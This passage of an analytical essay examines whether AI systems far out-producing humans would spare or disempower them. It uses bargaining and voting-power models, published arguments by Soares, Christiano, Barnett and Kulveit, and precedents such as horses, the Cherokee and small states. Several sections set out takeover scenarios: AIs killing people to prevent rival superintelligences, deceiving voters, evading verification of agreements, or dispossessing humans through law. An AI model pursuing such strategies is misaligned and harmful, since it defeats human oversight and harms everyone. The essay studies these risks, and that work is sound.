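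Real shifts could be more abrupt. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to improve with more computing power and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and to improve faster still if AIs help design their successors. He also points out that some compromises would shift the balance of power. People could demand more from AIs that had agreed to an off-switch, because those AIs would be weaker. Even a limited right to self-improvement would make AIs stronger, so they could demand more.

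The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have found an important exception, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. If a state can see a rival's military build-up from the start, it can threaten to attack before the build-up pays off, and the rival will not begin. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about what the rival is doing. A better algorithm is easier to hide than a data centre or a power station. Unlike a rival state, machines are also being built by people, who could build them more slowly. Goldstein recommends limits on the growth of AI capabilities for this reason, along with better ways to measure them.

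People might also fight each other before any AI is strong enough to fight them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to governments and finds a significant risk that one state would attack another to stop it from developing superintelligence first.

If people could be sure that much stronger machines would have no use for human land or energy, the machines' promise to leave them alone would need no enforcement, and people would have less reason to attack while the two sides were equally strong. The claim that a far larger AI economy would ignore humans would therefore be most valuable before the AI economy grew that large. But people could not test the claim then, and AIs that planned to take everything later would have every reason to tell them it was true.

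## Competition for influence

People with no chance of winning a war against machines could still limit what those machines did, as lawmakers or power station operators. Becoming a thousand times richer would not automatically free an AI from these limits.

### Why growth doesn't create more influence

Economic growth can give everybody more food and more computing power, but it can't give everybody more say over the same decision. If a parliament gave each member ten votes instead of one, nobody would have more power. One member's influence over a law can grow only if somebody else's shrinks, so influence is a positional good, like the city housing in Tyssedal's examples. Having more energy than it can use doesn't bring an AI closer to controlling the courts or give it a reason to stop caring who appoints the judges.

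Growth does create new decisions, however. If machines settled the asteroid belt, people could keep control of Earth and let the machines decide who mined which asteroid. That would reduce competition as long as neither side's decisions had much effect on the other. It would stop working if people on Earth could still build dangerous new AIs, or if the machines' solar collectors blocked Earth's sunlight.

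Influence is also only loosely related to economic output. Britain and France each produce about 3% of world output, but either can veto a resolution in the United Nations Security Council. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as the United States. Laws and property rights can keep a small party powerful as long as larger parties respect them.

People's power to switch machines off could disappear in a single day if AIs gained control of enough power stations, but it doesn't shrink steadily as the machine economy grows. It might become unusable sooner if hospitals, farms and water pumps all ran on AI, because switching the machines off would then kill many people, and the AIs would know that nobody was likely to do it. People could therefore still be serious competitors for influence when AI output is 1,000 times human output, or have no influence left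 when it is only twice as large.

### Holding the balance between AI blocs

Suppose AIs and people settle disputes by majority vote, and votes are roughly proportional to output. People have 10 votes out of 100 and AIs have 90, which corresponds to AI output nine times human output. If the AIs vote as a bloc, they win however people vote.

If the AIs split into two rival blocs with 45 votes each and people hold the other 10, no party has a majority, but any two together do. People are then as powerful as either bloc. The usual measure of this power, the Shapley–Shubik index, is based on every order in which the parties could join a coalition. A party's score is the share of those orders in which its votes complete the majority. Three parties can join in six orders, and the second to join always completes the majority. People come second in two of the six, so they hold a third of the voting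 power.

The result changes sharply with the number of blocs.

| AI blocs | Votes per bloc | Human votes | Human share of voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0% |
| 2 | 45 | 10 | 33% |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 0% |
| 4 | 22.5 | 10 | 20% |
| 5 | 18 | 10 | 0% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 9% |
| 90 | 1 | 10 | 11% |

With three AI blocs, people are powerless again, because any two blocs have 60 votes and people can only bring a single bloc up to 40. Luxembourg was in a similar position in the European Economic Community. From 1958, many measures needed 12 of the 17 votes in the Community's Council. Luxembourg had one vote, and the other five members had four or two each. The others' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never total exactly 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have made a difference.

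With two AI blocs, people hold the balance of power only if neither bloc has a majority, so the gap between the blocs' vote shares must be smaller than the human share. If votes are proportional to output, the gap must be less than 9 percentage points when the AI economy is 10 times the size of the human one, and less than 0.1 points when it is 1,000 times the size. Even in the second case, people would have a third of the voting power if the blocs were almost equal, but a tiny shift in votes between the blocs could give one a majority and leave people with no voting power.

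The index also treats every coalition as equally likely, but two AI blocs that both wanted human land would probably vote together on land, whatever else they disagreed about.

Holding the balance of power can also put people at risk. A bloc that needs human votes may offer people a good deal, but it may also look for easier ways to win. With 45 votes of its own, it needs only six of the ten human votes, so it could try to persuade or deceive some people instead of bargaining with all of them. It might even want to get rid of people. If the blocs have 46 and 44 votes, the larger one needs an ally while people can vote, but has a majority on its own if they can't. The smaller bloc would then lose all its power, so it has a strong reason to protect people.

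### A second superintelligence

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would have a separate reason to kill everyone, which is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another if nobody stopped them. He concedes that humanity alone might be no match for the first AI, but a second superintelligence could be a problem for it. The first AI could make all its infrastructure strong enough to withstand any challenger, or monitor people closely enough to catch every attempt to build one, but Soares thinks killing people would be easier.

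This directly challenges the claim about size, because the danger to the AI doesn't depend on how much people produce. But a newcomer would start far behind. If the first AI's economy doubles once a year and the newcomer's doubles twice a year, the newcomer would need a little over three years to catch up from a tenth of the size, and ten years from a thousandth. A large lead gives the first AI more time to notice a challenger, though a challenger could do serious damage without catching up, such as by breaking into the first AI's computers.

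A commenter on Soares's post who agreed with nearly all of Christiano's criticisms of it replied that an AI society could easily spare the resources to police people with the superintelligent guards mentioned earlier. The guards could also look after people's homes and control the technology around them. They would only be extra copies of systems the society already used everywhere.

Whether an AI could easily spare the resources depends on the size of its economy. If the guards used a kilowatt per person, roughly what one of today's top AI chips draws, guarding everybody would take 8 terawatts. That would be 4% of the AI economy's energy if it used ten times as much as people do now, and 0.04% if it used a thousand times as much. The share would fall to a trillionth only if the economy captured about 2% of the Sun's output. Guards that each ran on 20 watts, about as much as a human brain,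 would make these shares fifty times smaller.

An AI might not have to watch people individually. Building a leading AI system currently takes enormous data centres and chips from a handful of factories. An AI that controlled these could leave people alone until better software made it possible to build a superintelligence on an ordinary computer.

Soares's argument seems most plausible just after the first superintelligence appears, when people still own most of the chips and the AI has little to spare for guards. The commenter's reply is much more convincing for an economy that makes its own chips and spans the solar system, but people would have to survive the earlier period to benefit. An AI economy ten times the size of the human one could probably spare the resources for guards, but they would take up a noticeable share.

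If several AIs already exist, killing people would also achieve less than Soares suggests. Any of those AIs could build a dangerous successor faster than people could, so each would need strong defences anyway, and these would also work against human-built challengers. A single, completely indifferent AI would still choose whichever option used fewer resources, and killing people once would take less energy than guarding them forever. The commenter's reply therefore helps people only if the AI has at least a slight reason to keep them alive. Even then, the AI would be guarding them because it saw them as potential rivals.

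### Wars and races between AIs

Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after an AI takeover, the most likely reason is that powerful AIs were fighting each other. An AI that grew a few days faster than its rivals might end up with a much larger share of everything, so it might strip the land or poison the air to get ahead, even though AI society as a whole would gain almost nothing in the long run from growing a few days faster.

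A short lead matters more when growth is fast. If two otherwise identical AI economies double every year, a two-day lead makes one only 0.4% larger than the other. If they double every week, the same lead makes it 22% larger. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest if growth is extremely fast, or if whoever reaches some resource first can keep everyone else away from it.

Resources taken from people could also give one AI the lead. Suppose that people produce 1 unit and two AIs produce 5 each. If one AI seizes what people have and uses it equally well, it becomes 20% larger than its rival. If the AI economy is instead 1,000 times the size of the human one, with the AIs producing 500 each, the seizure gives a lead of only 0.2%, or about a day's growth if output doubles every year. A single AI in charge of everything could easily forgo such a small gain. Two closely matched AIs at war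 might not be able to, and each might also worry that the other would seize the resources first.

Christiano expects weak AIs to be dangerous for much the same reason. They might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or find that they couldn't be safe from people without killing them. A larger machine economy would reduce this danger, since people would be less of a threat to it, but not the danger from wars between AIs, which could be evenly matched however large the economy was.

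Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could fairly easily gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, people would be less likely to be caught between rival AIs, but they would face one bloc with 90 votes.

Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, describes a race among AIs to expand that could kill people even if every AI in it slightly preferred them to live. This would happen only if the AIs couldn't agree to slow down and an AI that tried to keep people alive would lose a substantial share of its resources by doing so. AIs with no interest in rapid expansion could prevent it only by reaching an agreement with the AIs that wanted it or by fighting them.

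He also thinks mass deaths become more likely if there are many rogue AIs, because at least one of them might benefit from something like a pandemic. An AI that had won most but not all of the power might exterminate people because they still threatened it slightly. But it might also want human allies for a while, which would be a reason to kill fewer people. These cases resemble the voting example, where a small group can be worth protecting or removing because its support matters.

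The most uncertain part of this competition is whether AIs could coordinate. If one AI pauses its growth for a month to protect the human habitat, a rival that doubles in size every year gains about 6% on it. If both wait, neither falls behind, so even a weak preference for human survival could be enough to make them agree. Each would need a way to check that the other was waiting, and superintelligent AIs might be good at both designing and evading such checks.

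Better coordination wouldn't necessarily help people. Two AIs that could agree to protect the air could also agree to divide up everybody's land. In the voting example, an agreement like that would turn two blocs of 45 into one bloc of 90. People would be safest if AIs could make the first kind of agreement but not the second, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

### Losing influence without a fight

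People could also lose their influence without any AI plotting against them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and businesses serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The second reason may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

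Governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily disregard them. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that live on taxes from AI companies to face similar incentives. Governments also need human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders and have relatives among the people they would have to suppress. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove this restraint on governments. Laws drafted by AI might also become too complicated for people to use without AI help.

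Workers can influence firms by striking and customers by boycotting, but strikes accomplish little if AI can do the work. Firms that insist on human oversight may also lose out to firms that don't, so managers trying to stay in business could cause people to lose control even if none of them wants that.

Suppose a government taxes human and machine output at the same rate. If machines produce ten times as much as people, people pay 9% of the taxes, and if machines produce 1,000 times as much, people pay 0.1%. The government would then lose very little revenue if it neglected its citizens and they all stopped working. People would get less attention as the machine economy grew, as the claim about size predicts, but in this case the neglect would harm them.

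The result would be different if people owned the machines, since the taxes would then come from human owners. But owning machines gives people less bargaining power than working does, because workers can stop working, while a machine keeps running after a government seizes it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever, with new tools for making and sharing art, but have little influence within modern states. Under absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs. AI firms might outbid them for land and energy, or businesses might stop maintaining the supply chains people need because people spend too little to matter.

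They also compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems that feed them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a reason to doubt that comparison. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farming extracts something useful from them, and technologically mature superintelligences would have no such use for humanity. That makes exploitation less likely, but people could still be unable to afford food because nobody needs their work.

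Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on governments to correct what markets get wrong can simply move the problem. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI profits and pay everybody an income. But citizens would then depend on the government for money, and it would no longer depend on them for taxes, so they would have less power over it just when they needed it most. AI companies could meanwhile use their wealth to influence both voters and legislators.

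Norway is evidence against pessimism about rentier states. It was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' work. However, most working-age Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes, and Norwegians still staff the police and the army, so Norway is weak evidence about a country where machines do all of this.

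Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one treat technology as the main cause of events and leave out organised resistance. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but not feedback that could slow or reverse the process. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can decide not to walk through. He also points out that people act on what they believe is coming, as when a rumour of bankruptcy causes a run on a healthy bank. Fear of losing control to AI could therefore cause a major social conflict before AI is capable of taking control. Jedlička calls such a conflict a "social singularity".

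Jedlička is probably right that billions of people wouldn't lose their livelihoods quietly. But Kulveit and colleagues expect economic and political pressures to make resistance hard to organise, and Jedlička doesn't show that it would succeed. Its chances would be best early on, when a strike could still stop an economy and soldiers could still refuse to fire. People who resisted would also become competitors for influence again, at least to anyone who wanted to keep automating. So his objection is a reason to doubt that the decline would be peaceful, but only a weak reason to expect a good outcome.

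### Retirement under the law

Matthew Barnett also expects people to become economically obsolete, but he thinks it will happen peacefully. He forecasts that wages may fall below subsistence, but he believes people will probably have time to prepare for a comfortable retirement, living on their property and government payments. He predicts that AIs will enforce the law on each other, through legal systems that develop out of today's and keep many of their features. He doesn't expect human officials to keep AIs under control indefinitely.

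*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* compares AIs with genetically engineered humans, who might eventually surpass everyone else in intelligence and persuasiveness. Barnett expects these humans would largely work within existing institutions instead of overthrowing the government. The comparison suggests that intelligence alone doesn't make people revolt. It is less helpful for predicting what an AI indifferent to humans would do, because engineered humans would presumably have parents, friends and ordinary human feelings.

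Barnett's argument about property is stronger. If AIs confiscated everything people owned, they would set a precedent that other AIs might later use against them. It might also be hard to decide whose property to take. He expects a wide range of AIs, many of them only as intelligent as their simple jobs require, so there might be no clear line between productive AIs and unproductive people. A movement against idle owners could also threaten rich AIs.

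The output ratio matters here. Suppose that people own 1 unit of property and AIs own r, and that confiscation creates a probability p that an AI will later lose everything in the same way. On average, AIs expect to end up with (1 − p)(r + 1) if they confiscate and r if they don't. Confiscation is a bad bet if

p > 1/(r + 1).

At a ratio of 10, the added risk would have to exceed 9% to protect people, but at 1,000, a risk above 0.1% would be enough. A larger machine economy would therefore make people's property safer, provided that AIs worried about the precedent and couldn't get much more from the property than its current owners could.

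However, AIs might find a way to take human property without endangering their own. A rule that applied only to biological humans would be easy to write, and very capable AIs might be confident that it would never be extended to AIs. They might also be able to coordinate well enough to enforce it, although Barnett doubts that a society with quadrillions of members could.

AIs with enough influence over legislation could push humans off their land without breaking the law, by passing a land tax based on what machines would earn from each site. Farmers and homeowners who couldn't pay would have to sell, and every sale would respect their property rights. Barnett's retired humans would therefore need both an AI society that obeyed the law and enough political influence to prevent taxes like that.

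Today's pensioners can often count on younger voters for support, partly because most young people expect to grow old. An AI wouldn't expect to become an elderly human. But Barnett thinks some people will copy their minds into computers or improve their own intelligence enough to keep up with AIs. They might retain some influence and might use it to protect those who stayed as they were.

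## Past encounters between unequal societies and species

Nobody has yet seen a machine economy ten times the size of the human one, so both sides of the argument cite precedents such as horses after tractors arrived, Native Americans after settlers arrived, small countries with giant neighbours, and wild animals in a world full of people. These cases differ from AI in many ways, but we can use them to test roughly whether the weaker party suffered because it was a rival or because it occupied something the stronger party could use.

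### Horses after the engine

The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution began. Railways had taken over long-distance haulage by then, but horses still ploughed fields, pulled carts over short distances, worked in mines and carried soldiers. By 1924 fewer than two million remained. In a passage reprinted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, the economic historian Gregory Clark points out that there was always a wage at which all these horses could have stayed employed, but it was too low to cover their feed.

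*Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts how people often wrongly predicted that horses would become obsolete, even before the internal combustion engine. A horse can pull about 50 times as much by canal boat as by cart, so some observers in the 18th century expected canals to put horses out of work. Instead, cheaper transport led people to send far more goods. Railways did ruin competing coach services. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to reach the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

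Canals and railways replaced horses at only a few tasks, but engines eventually replaced them at nearly everything. The change was slow, and most American farms in 1940 still had horses or mules but no tractor. The American horse population had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960. So the fact that machines increased the demand for human work for two centuries is weak evidence about what would happen once machines could do all of it.

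The essay uses an example to explain why comparative advantage didn't save the horse. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A horse that ploughs an acre frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If hauling earns 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds $1 a day and is worth keeping if its upkeep is 60 cents a day. If more tractors push the price of hauling down to 5 cents, the horse adds only 50 cents, and the farmer does better without it.

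But the price of hay also halved between 1910 and 1930, and readers of the essay wondered why the horse's earnings fell faster than its upkeep. One possible answer is that stables, vets and the farmer's time did not get cheaper. Another is that towns rebuilt their roads for cars and removed the places to tie up a horse, so horses became less useful even though they were as strong as before. The same could happen to an office worker whose job is mostly talking to colleagues, once AIs have replaced 99% of those colleagues.

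Horses also took up a lot of land. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that draft animals on American farms ate the output of about 22% of harvested cropland between 1880 and 1920, and that animals in cities and mines ate the output of another 5%. The land that fed them peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915. As tractors replaced the animals, farmers switched this land to growing food and fibre for people. Each farm horse had needed about 3 acres that had other uses, even though nobody regarded horses as rivals.

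Unlike people, horses could not own property, vote or go on strike, and their owners decided how many foals to breed. Most of the decline in their numbers came from breeding fewer of them. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, inspected meat plants slaughtered only about 6%. The horse is therefore a good model for a worker who owns nothing and whose employer controls everything else, but a poor one for a person with savings, a house and a vote.

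Americans now keep perhaps twice as many horses as in 1960, although the counts aren't strictly comparable. The American economy has grown more than sixfold since then and can easily spare the land, but the horses came back because people enjoy riding and racing them. This supports Christiano's view that even a faint preference matters once resources are plentiful, though an AI indifferent to humans would have no such preference.

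### What settlers wanted from the Cherokee

In an essay about sunlight published by MIRI, Yudkowsky cites the fate of Native Americans as one example of the limits of Ricardo's law, because their land could be worth more to Europeans than their labour. The history of the Cherokee, who lived in and around the southern Appalachians, can be used to test this, because colonists wanted different things from them at different times.

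For much of the 18th century, colonists wanted deerskins and military allies. Charleston shipped about 54,000 deerskins a year between 1699 and 1715, which traders bought from Cherokee and other Native hunters. In 1730 seven Cherokee travelled to London and agreed to trade only with Britain and to fight on its side. The alliance later broke down, and in 1761 British-led troops burned fifteen Cherokee towns. But two years later Britain forbade its colonists to settle west of the Appalachians, partly because wars with Native peoples were so expensive, so the Cherokee's ability to fight helped protect their land at that time.

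The Cherokee lost land through rivalry with the Americans during the American Revolution. Most Cherokee sided with Britain, and they had to give up large areas after American militias destroyed their towns in 1776. Fighting continued until 1794.

By the 1820s the Cherokee were no longer a military threat to the United States. Several hundred of them had fought beside Andrew Jackson, the future president, at the Battle of Horseshoe Bend in 1814. The trade in deerskins had collapsed, so settlers had little reason to want Cherokee hunters nearby. But their land had become much more valuable. The cotton gin, invented in 1793, had made cotton profitable across the inland South, and a gold rush began in northern Georgia in 1829.

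Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, when the United States had 12.9 million people. A census five years later counted about 16,500 Cherokee east of the Mississippi, so Americans outnumbered them by nearly 800 to 1. In 1832 Georgia gave away Cherokee land to its citizens by lottery, in farms of 160 acres and gold lots of 40 acres. The Supreme Court ruled that year that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling. In December 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without their government's authority, signed a treaty that gave up all their eastern land for $5 million. The Senate approved it by a single vote, despite a petition with about 15,000 Cherokee names. Soldiers forced most of the nation to leave in 1838. The usual estimate is about 4,000 deaths, although the records are poor.

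The Cherokee lost the last of their homeland when they were least dangerous and most outnumbered, but also when their land was worth most to others. About a thousand of them managed to stay in the mountains of North Carolina, where farmers and miners had less use for the land. Events further north followed a similar pattern. For two centuries, the Hudson's Bay Company mostly left Native hunters on the land in what is now western Canada because it needed them to supply furs. Canada took over the territory in 1870 and wanted it for wheat farms and a railway. By 1877 it had obtained most of the prairies through seven treaties.

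In 1827 the Cherokee adopted a constitution that declared them a sovereign nation, and Georgia's politicians refused to accept a separate government inside the state. The Cherokee were competitors for influence even though they were a small minority, which explains part of Georgia's hostility. This is evidence against the claim that a much larger society would not treat a smaller one as a competitor.

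The House of Representatives passed the Removal Act by only 102 votes to 97. Many Americans opposed removal on moral grounds, but the people who stood to gain from the land wanted it more. A society of AIs might likewise dispossess humans even if nearly half of its members cared about people a little.

This history is a limited guide to AI for two reasons. First, epidemics had greatly weakened the Cherokee long before removal, and smallpox may have killed half of them in 1738 and 1739. Second, settlers wanted the same fertile valleys as the Cherokee because both lived on crops, whereas machines need electricity, cooling and minerals, and could use deserts that few people want. The precedent is therefore most worrying for people who live on sites that would be valuable for machines.

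### Small states beside large ones

France's economy is about 300 times the size of Monaco's, and France leaves Monaco alone. Dozens of other tiny countries are safe beside much larger ones. These are probably the most encouraging examples for the view that a large enough power loses interest in small ones.

Half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist, according to the political scientist Tanisha Fazal in *State Death*. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared about once every three years. In an earlier statistical analysis, *State Death in the International System* (2004), she found that the conquest and occupation of whole states virtually ceased after 1945. Countries did not become more equal in 1945, and decolonisation soon created many very small, weak states, nearly all of which survived. Differences in size therefore can't explain why small states became so much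 safer.

Fazal found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival. Its location mattered more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others, because each rival feared that the other would take the buffer first, and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. Poland lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria, which had divided all of it among themselves by 1795. Germany invaded Luxembourg in both 1914 and 1940 on its way to fight France, although Luxembourg threatened nobody.

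This is a bad precedent for people living between two AI blocs of similar strength, and it supports Christiano's worry about wars between AIs.

Fazal attributes the change after 1945 to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted and enforced. In *Conquest Is Back* (2025), she warned that the norm was crumbling. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was unusual because Russia tried to take an entire country, but she thought other governments might be tempted to start wars of conquest if Russia kept even part of Ukraine. If she is right, small states are safe only while somebody powerful is willing to protect them.

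The norm against conquest may protect whole countries better than parts of them. In *Taking Territory*, Altman (2026) examined 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Large conquests became rarer, but governments kept seizing small areas, usually quickly and in the hope of avoiding a war. An AI could similarly take people's resources one river or power station at a time, without ever taking enough to provoke a fight. Altman also found that leaders often seize territory to improve their image, for domestic political reasons, or because military officers are ambitious, so the value of land doesn't explain every conquest.

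Other scholars give more credit to nuclear weapons, or to the growing importance of skills, which are harder to seize than wheat fields. If skills are the reason, small countries may owe some of their safety to the value of their people's work. An AI that could do the work itself would be interested only in the land, energy and equipment, much as Iraq was interested in Kuwait's oil when it annexed the country in 1990. A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out the next year. For AIs to enforce the law on each other, as Barnett hopes, some would similarly have to defend people's property against the rest.

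### Is war likelier between equals?

The best historical evidence for the claim about size comes from statistics on war. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether war is more likely when two countries are about equally strong (parity) or when one is far stronger (preponderance). Balance-of-power theory holds that equality keeps the peace because each side can resist the other. Power transition theory holds that war is most likely when a rising country catches up with the leading one, which is close to saying that AIs and people would be rivals only while they were similarly strong. There is still no consensus, according to *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025).

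In *Overwhelming Preponderance as a Pacifying Condition Among Contiguous Asian Dyads, 1950–1969*, Erich Weede (1976) studied pairs of neighbouring Asian countries and argued that only a preponderance of at least ten to one substantially reduces the risk of war. His data mostly supported this, but the result was statistically significant only in combination with other explanations. His sample also covered only twenty years on one continent.

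*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer, 1992), a much larger study, found an effect in the same direction. It looked at every pair of states from 1816 to 1965 and identified six conditions that made war more likely. One was that neither state was overwhelmingly more powerful than the other, but this ranked fifth in importance, behind sharing a border, having no alliance, lacking an advanced economy and lacking democracy.

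The evidence that parity makes war more likely is stronger for great powers. Kim (1992) found that rough equality between rival sides, counting their allies, made war more likely between 1648 and 1815. Moul (2003) considered most of the evidence from pairs of states "poor and weak", partly because it ignored geography and alliances. After correcting for such problems, he found very strong evidence that parity encouraged war between great powers. AIs and people competing to run the world might resemble great powers more than they resemble two random countries.

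Findings on whether unequal power leads to conflict can depend on how researchers phrase the question. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter from an online textbook, analyses armed confrontations between states from 1816 to 2014. It measures a country's power by its share of the world's military spending, soldiers, iron and steel, energy use, population and city dwellers. Stronger countries were more likely to start a confrontation, but when the author asked only whether one would begin, regardless of who started it, unequal pairs of countries were less likely to have one. The author considers these results contradictory and admits not knowing why they differ.

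These findings may not conflict, because very unequal countries could fight less often overall while the stronger one still starts most of the fights. This is only partly reassuring for people facing a much larger machine economy, since it suggests any attack would probably come from the machines.

The chapter's estimates imply that when one country is ten times as strong as another, its odds of starting a confrontation are 21% higher than if the two were equal, and the weaker country's odds are 18% lower. By comparison, sharing a border multiplies the odds by about 23. The author concludes that the balance of power makes a negligible difference to the chance of conflict.

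*Gravitating toward War* (Hegre, 2008) raises a problem that matters more for AI. Hegre argues that, like gravity, conflict between two countries increases with their size and decreases with the distance between them. Powerful countries have more reasons to fight and are better able to do so. In his data, unequal pairs seem less prone to conflict than equal ones. But if one country becomes more powerful and the other stays the same, the risk of conflict rises, because the added power raises it more than the added inequality lowers it.

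That is the situation in which machines grow and the human economy doesn't. The relevant comparison is between the same two parties before and after one of them has grown, so comparing Monaco and France with two equal countries tells us little about it. On Hegre's evidence, growth would make conflict more likely. But his results on distance suggest that Schmidhuber's robots would be less dangerous in the asteroid belt than on Earth.

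Parity may also not cause conflict at all. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, points out that countries in the same region tend to become states at about the same time and develop in similar ways, so they are similar in strength as well as close enough to fight. When he controlled for the conditions under which states had formed, the relationship between parity and armed disputes between 1816 and 2001 disappeared. He found no relationship between parity and war in the same period. If he is right, getting past parity with AIs would not in itself make anybody safer.

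The speed at which relative power changes may matter more than the size of the gap. Fogg's MIT thesis, *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (2009), used more than 571,000 observations of nearly all pairs of states between 1821 and 2001. It found that war was more likely when relative power shifted quickly, and that the rising state usually didn't provoke it. This fits the models in which the declining side attacks while it still can. A machine economy that doubled every year would change the balance much faster than any country in the data did.

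The absence of war is a poor measure of safety. In June 1940 the Soviet Union sent ultimatums to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had about 6 million people between them to its 170 million. All three gave in, and by August they had lost their independence without a war. A study that counts only wars would classify these three very unequal pairs of states as peaceful. It would do the same for humans and machines if people gave machines whatever they demanded because resistance was hopeless.

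In Powell's (1996) model, war generally becomes more likely as the gap grows between how much power each side has and how much it owns. By that reasoning, humanity might be in the most danger when it had lost nearly all its power but still owned most of the land.

### Competition that only one side feels

Ecologists have a simple model in which a large population competes with a small one and hardly notices it. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed the equations in the 1920s, and they also underlie Gause's law about species that live off the same resources. For two species, the equations are

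dN₁/dt = g₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = g₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁)/K₂).

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and g₁ and g₂ are their growth rates when they have plenty of room. K₁ and K₂ are how many members of each species the habitat could support if that species had it to itself. The overlap terms, a₁₂ and a₂₁, measure how much of one species' room a member of the other species uses up, compared with a member of the same species. If a₂₁ is 0.002, every 500 members of species 1 leave room for one fewer member of species 2.

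Suppose species 2 is the small one and the habitat could support 1,000 of them. Each takes up as much of species 1's room as a member of species 1 does, so a₁₂ is 1, while a₂₁ is 0.002. The table shows where the two populations settle as the habitat becomes able to support more of species 1.

| Room for the large population (K₁) | Large population | Small population | Loss to the large population from sharing |
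|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,018 | 982 | 9.8% |
| 100,000 | 99,198 | 802 | 0.8% |
| 400,000 | 399,800 | 200 | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | None |

The claim about size holds very well for the larger population, which competition reduces by nearly 10% in the first row and by only 0.05% in the third. But in the third row the small population loses 80% of its members, and in the last row it dies out. This can happen without species 1 attacking or even noticing it, because a million members of species 1 use up room for 2,000 of species 2, and there was only room for 1,000. If species 2 grows by 5% a year in good conditions, it will shrink by about 5% a year once it is rare, halving every 14 years.

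The small population survives only if a₂₁N₁ is less than K₂, where a₂₁ is how much each member of the large population competes with the small one, N₁ is the size of the large population, and K₂ is the size the small population could reach on its own. For AI, this means that if the machine economy grew tenfold, each unit of it would have to use a tenth as much of what people need, or people would be worse off. Machines that expanded only in the asteroid belt would have no overlap with people's needs (a₂₁ = 0), so they could multiply indefinitely without harming people. Korinek reached the same condition in his economic model when he asked whether AIs would have any use for the scarce resources that people consume.

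The equations leave out nearly everything that might help people, including trade, law, foresight and negotiation. They prove only that a competitor can be too small to have a noticeable effect on its rival and still lose everything. Similarly, tall trees in a forest take light from the flowers beneath them while losing almost nothing to the flowers.

People have had this kind of effect on wild animals. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes, compared with 390 million tonnes for people and 630 million for livestock. People and their livestock outweigh them by about 50 to 1. Before humans spread around the world, wild land mammals probably weighed several times as much as they do now.

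Rivalry explains some of this decline. Farmers killed wolves because wolves ate their sheep. But in 2019 the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, IPBES, concluded that changes in land use had done more harm to nature on land and in fresh water since 1970 than anything else. Farmers who clear a forest to grow soya usually have nothing against the animals living in it. Direct exploitation, such as hunting and logging, came second on land and in fresh water but first in the sea, mainly because people want to eat fish.

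Some animals have recovered as people became richer. Europe now has more than 20,000 wolves, thanks to legal protection and to farmers abandoning poor land. So a powerful species can make room even for an animal it once treated as a rival. But people protected wolves because many wanted them to exist, and it helped that the land was no longer worth farming.

### Choosing cases and comparing them with AI

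People can easily pick precedents that support a conclusion they have already reached. Most small states that didn't survive are hard to find even in the statistics, unlike survivors such as Monaco. According to Rorotoko's *Before Colonization* (2025), an article about a book on states before colonial rule, most quantitative studies that include the 19th century cover only about a tenth of the states that existed then. They omit hundreds, including many in West Africa, where states were widespread and close together before European powers conquered them.

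This omission probably makes preponderance look safer than it was. European empires were usually far stronger than the African and Asian states they conquered, so a study of very unequal pairs should include those conquests. Adding them might reverse some of the findings about parity, but nobody can be sure without reliable figures for the missing states' power.

People who are pessimistic about AI also choose their examples selectively, and rarely mention weak groups that stronger ones left alone. The Sentinelese, who live on a small island in the Bay of Bengal, probably number between 50 and 200. India has about 1.4 billion people, and it forbids anyone to approach the island. When the Sentinelese killed an American missionary in 2018, India didn't punish them. This is one of the few real cases in which the stronger side outnumbers the weaker by millions to one and loses almost nothing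 by giving up the weaker side's resources.

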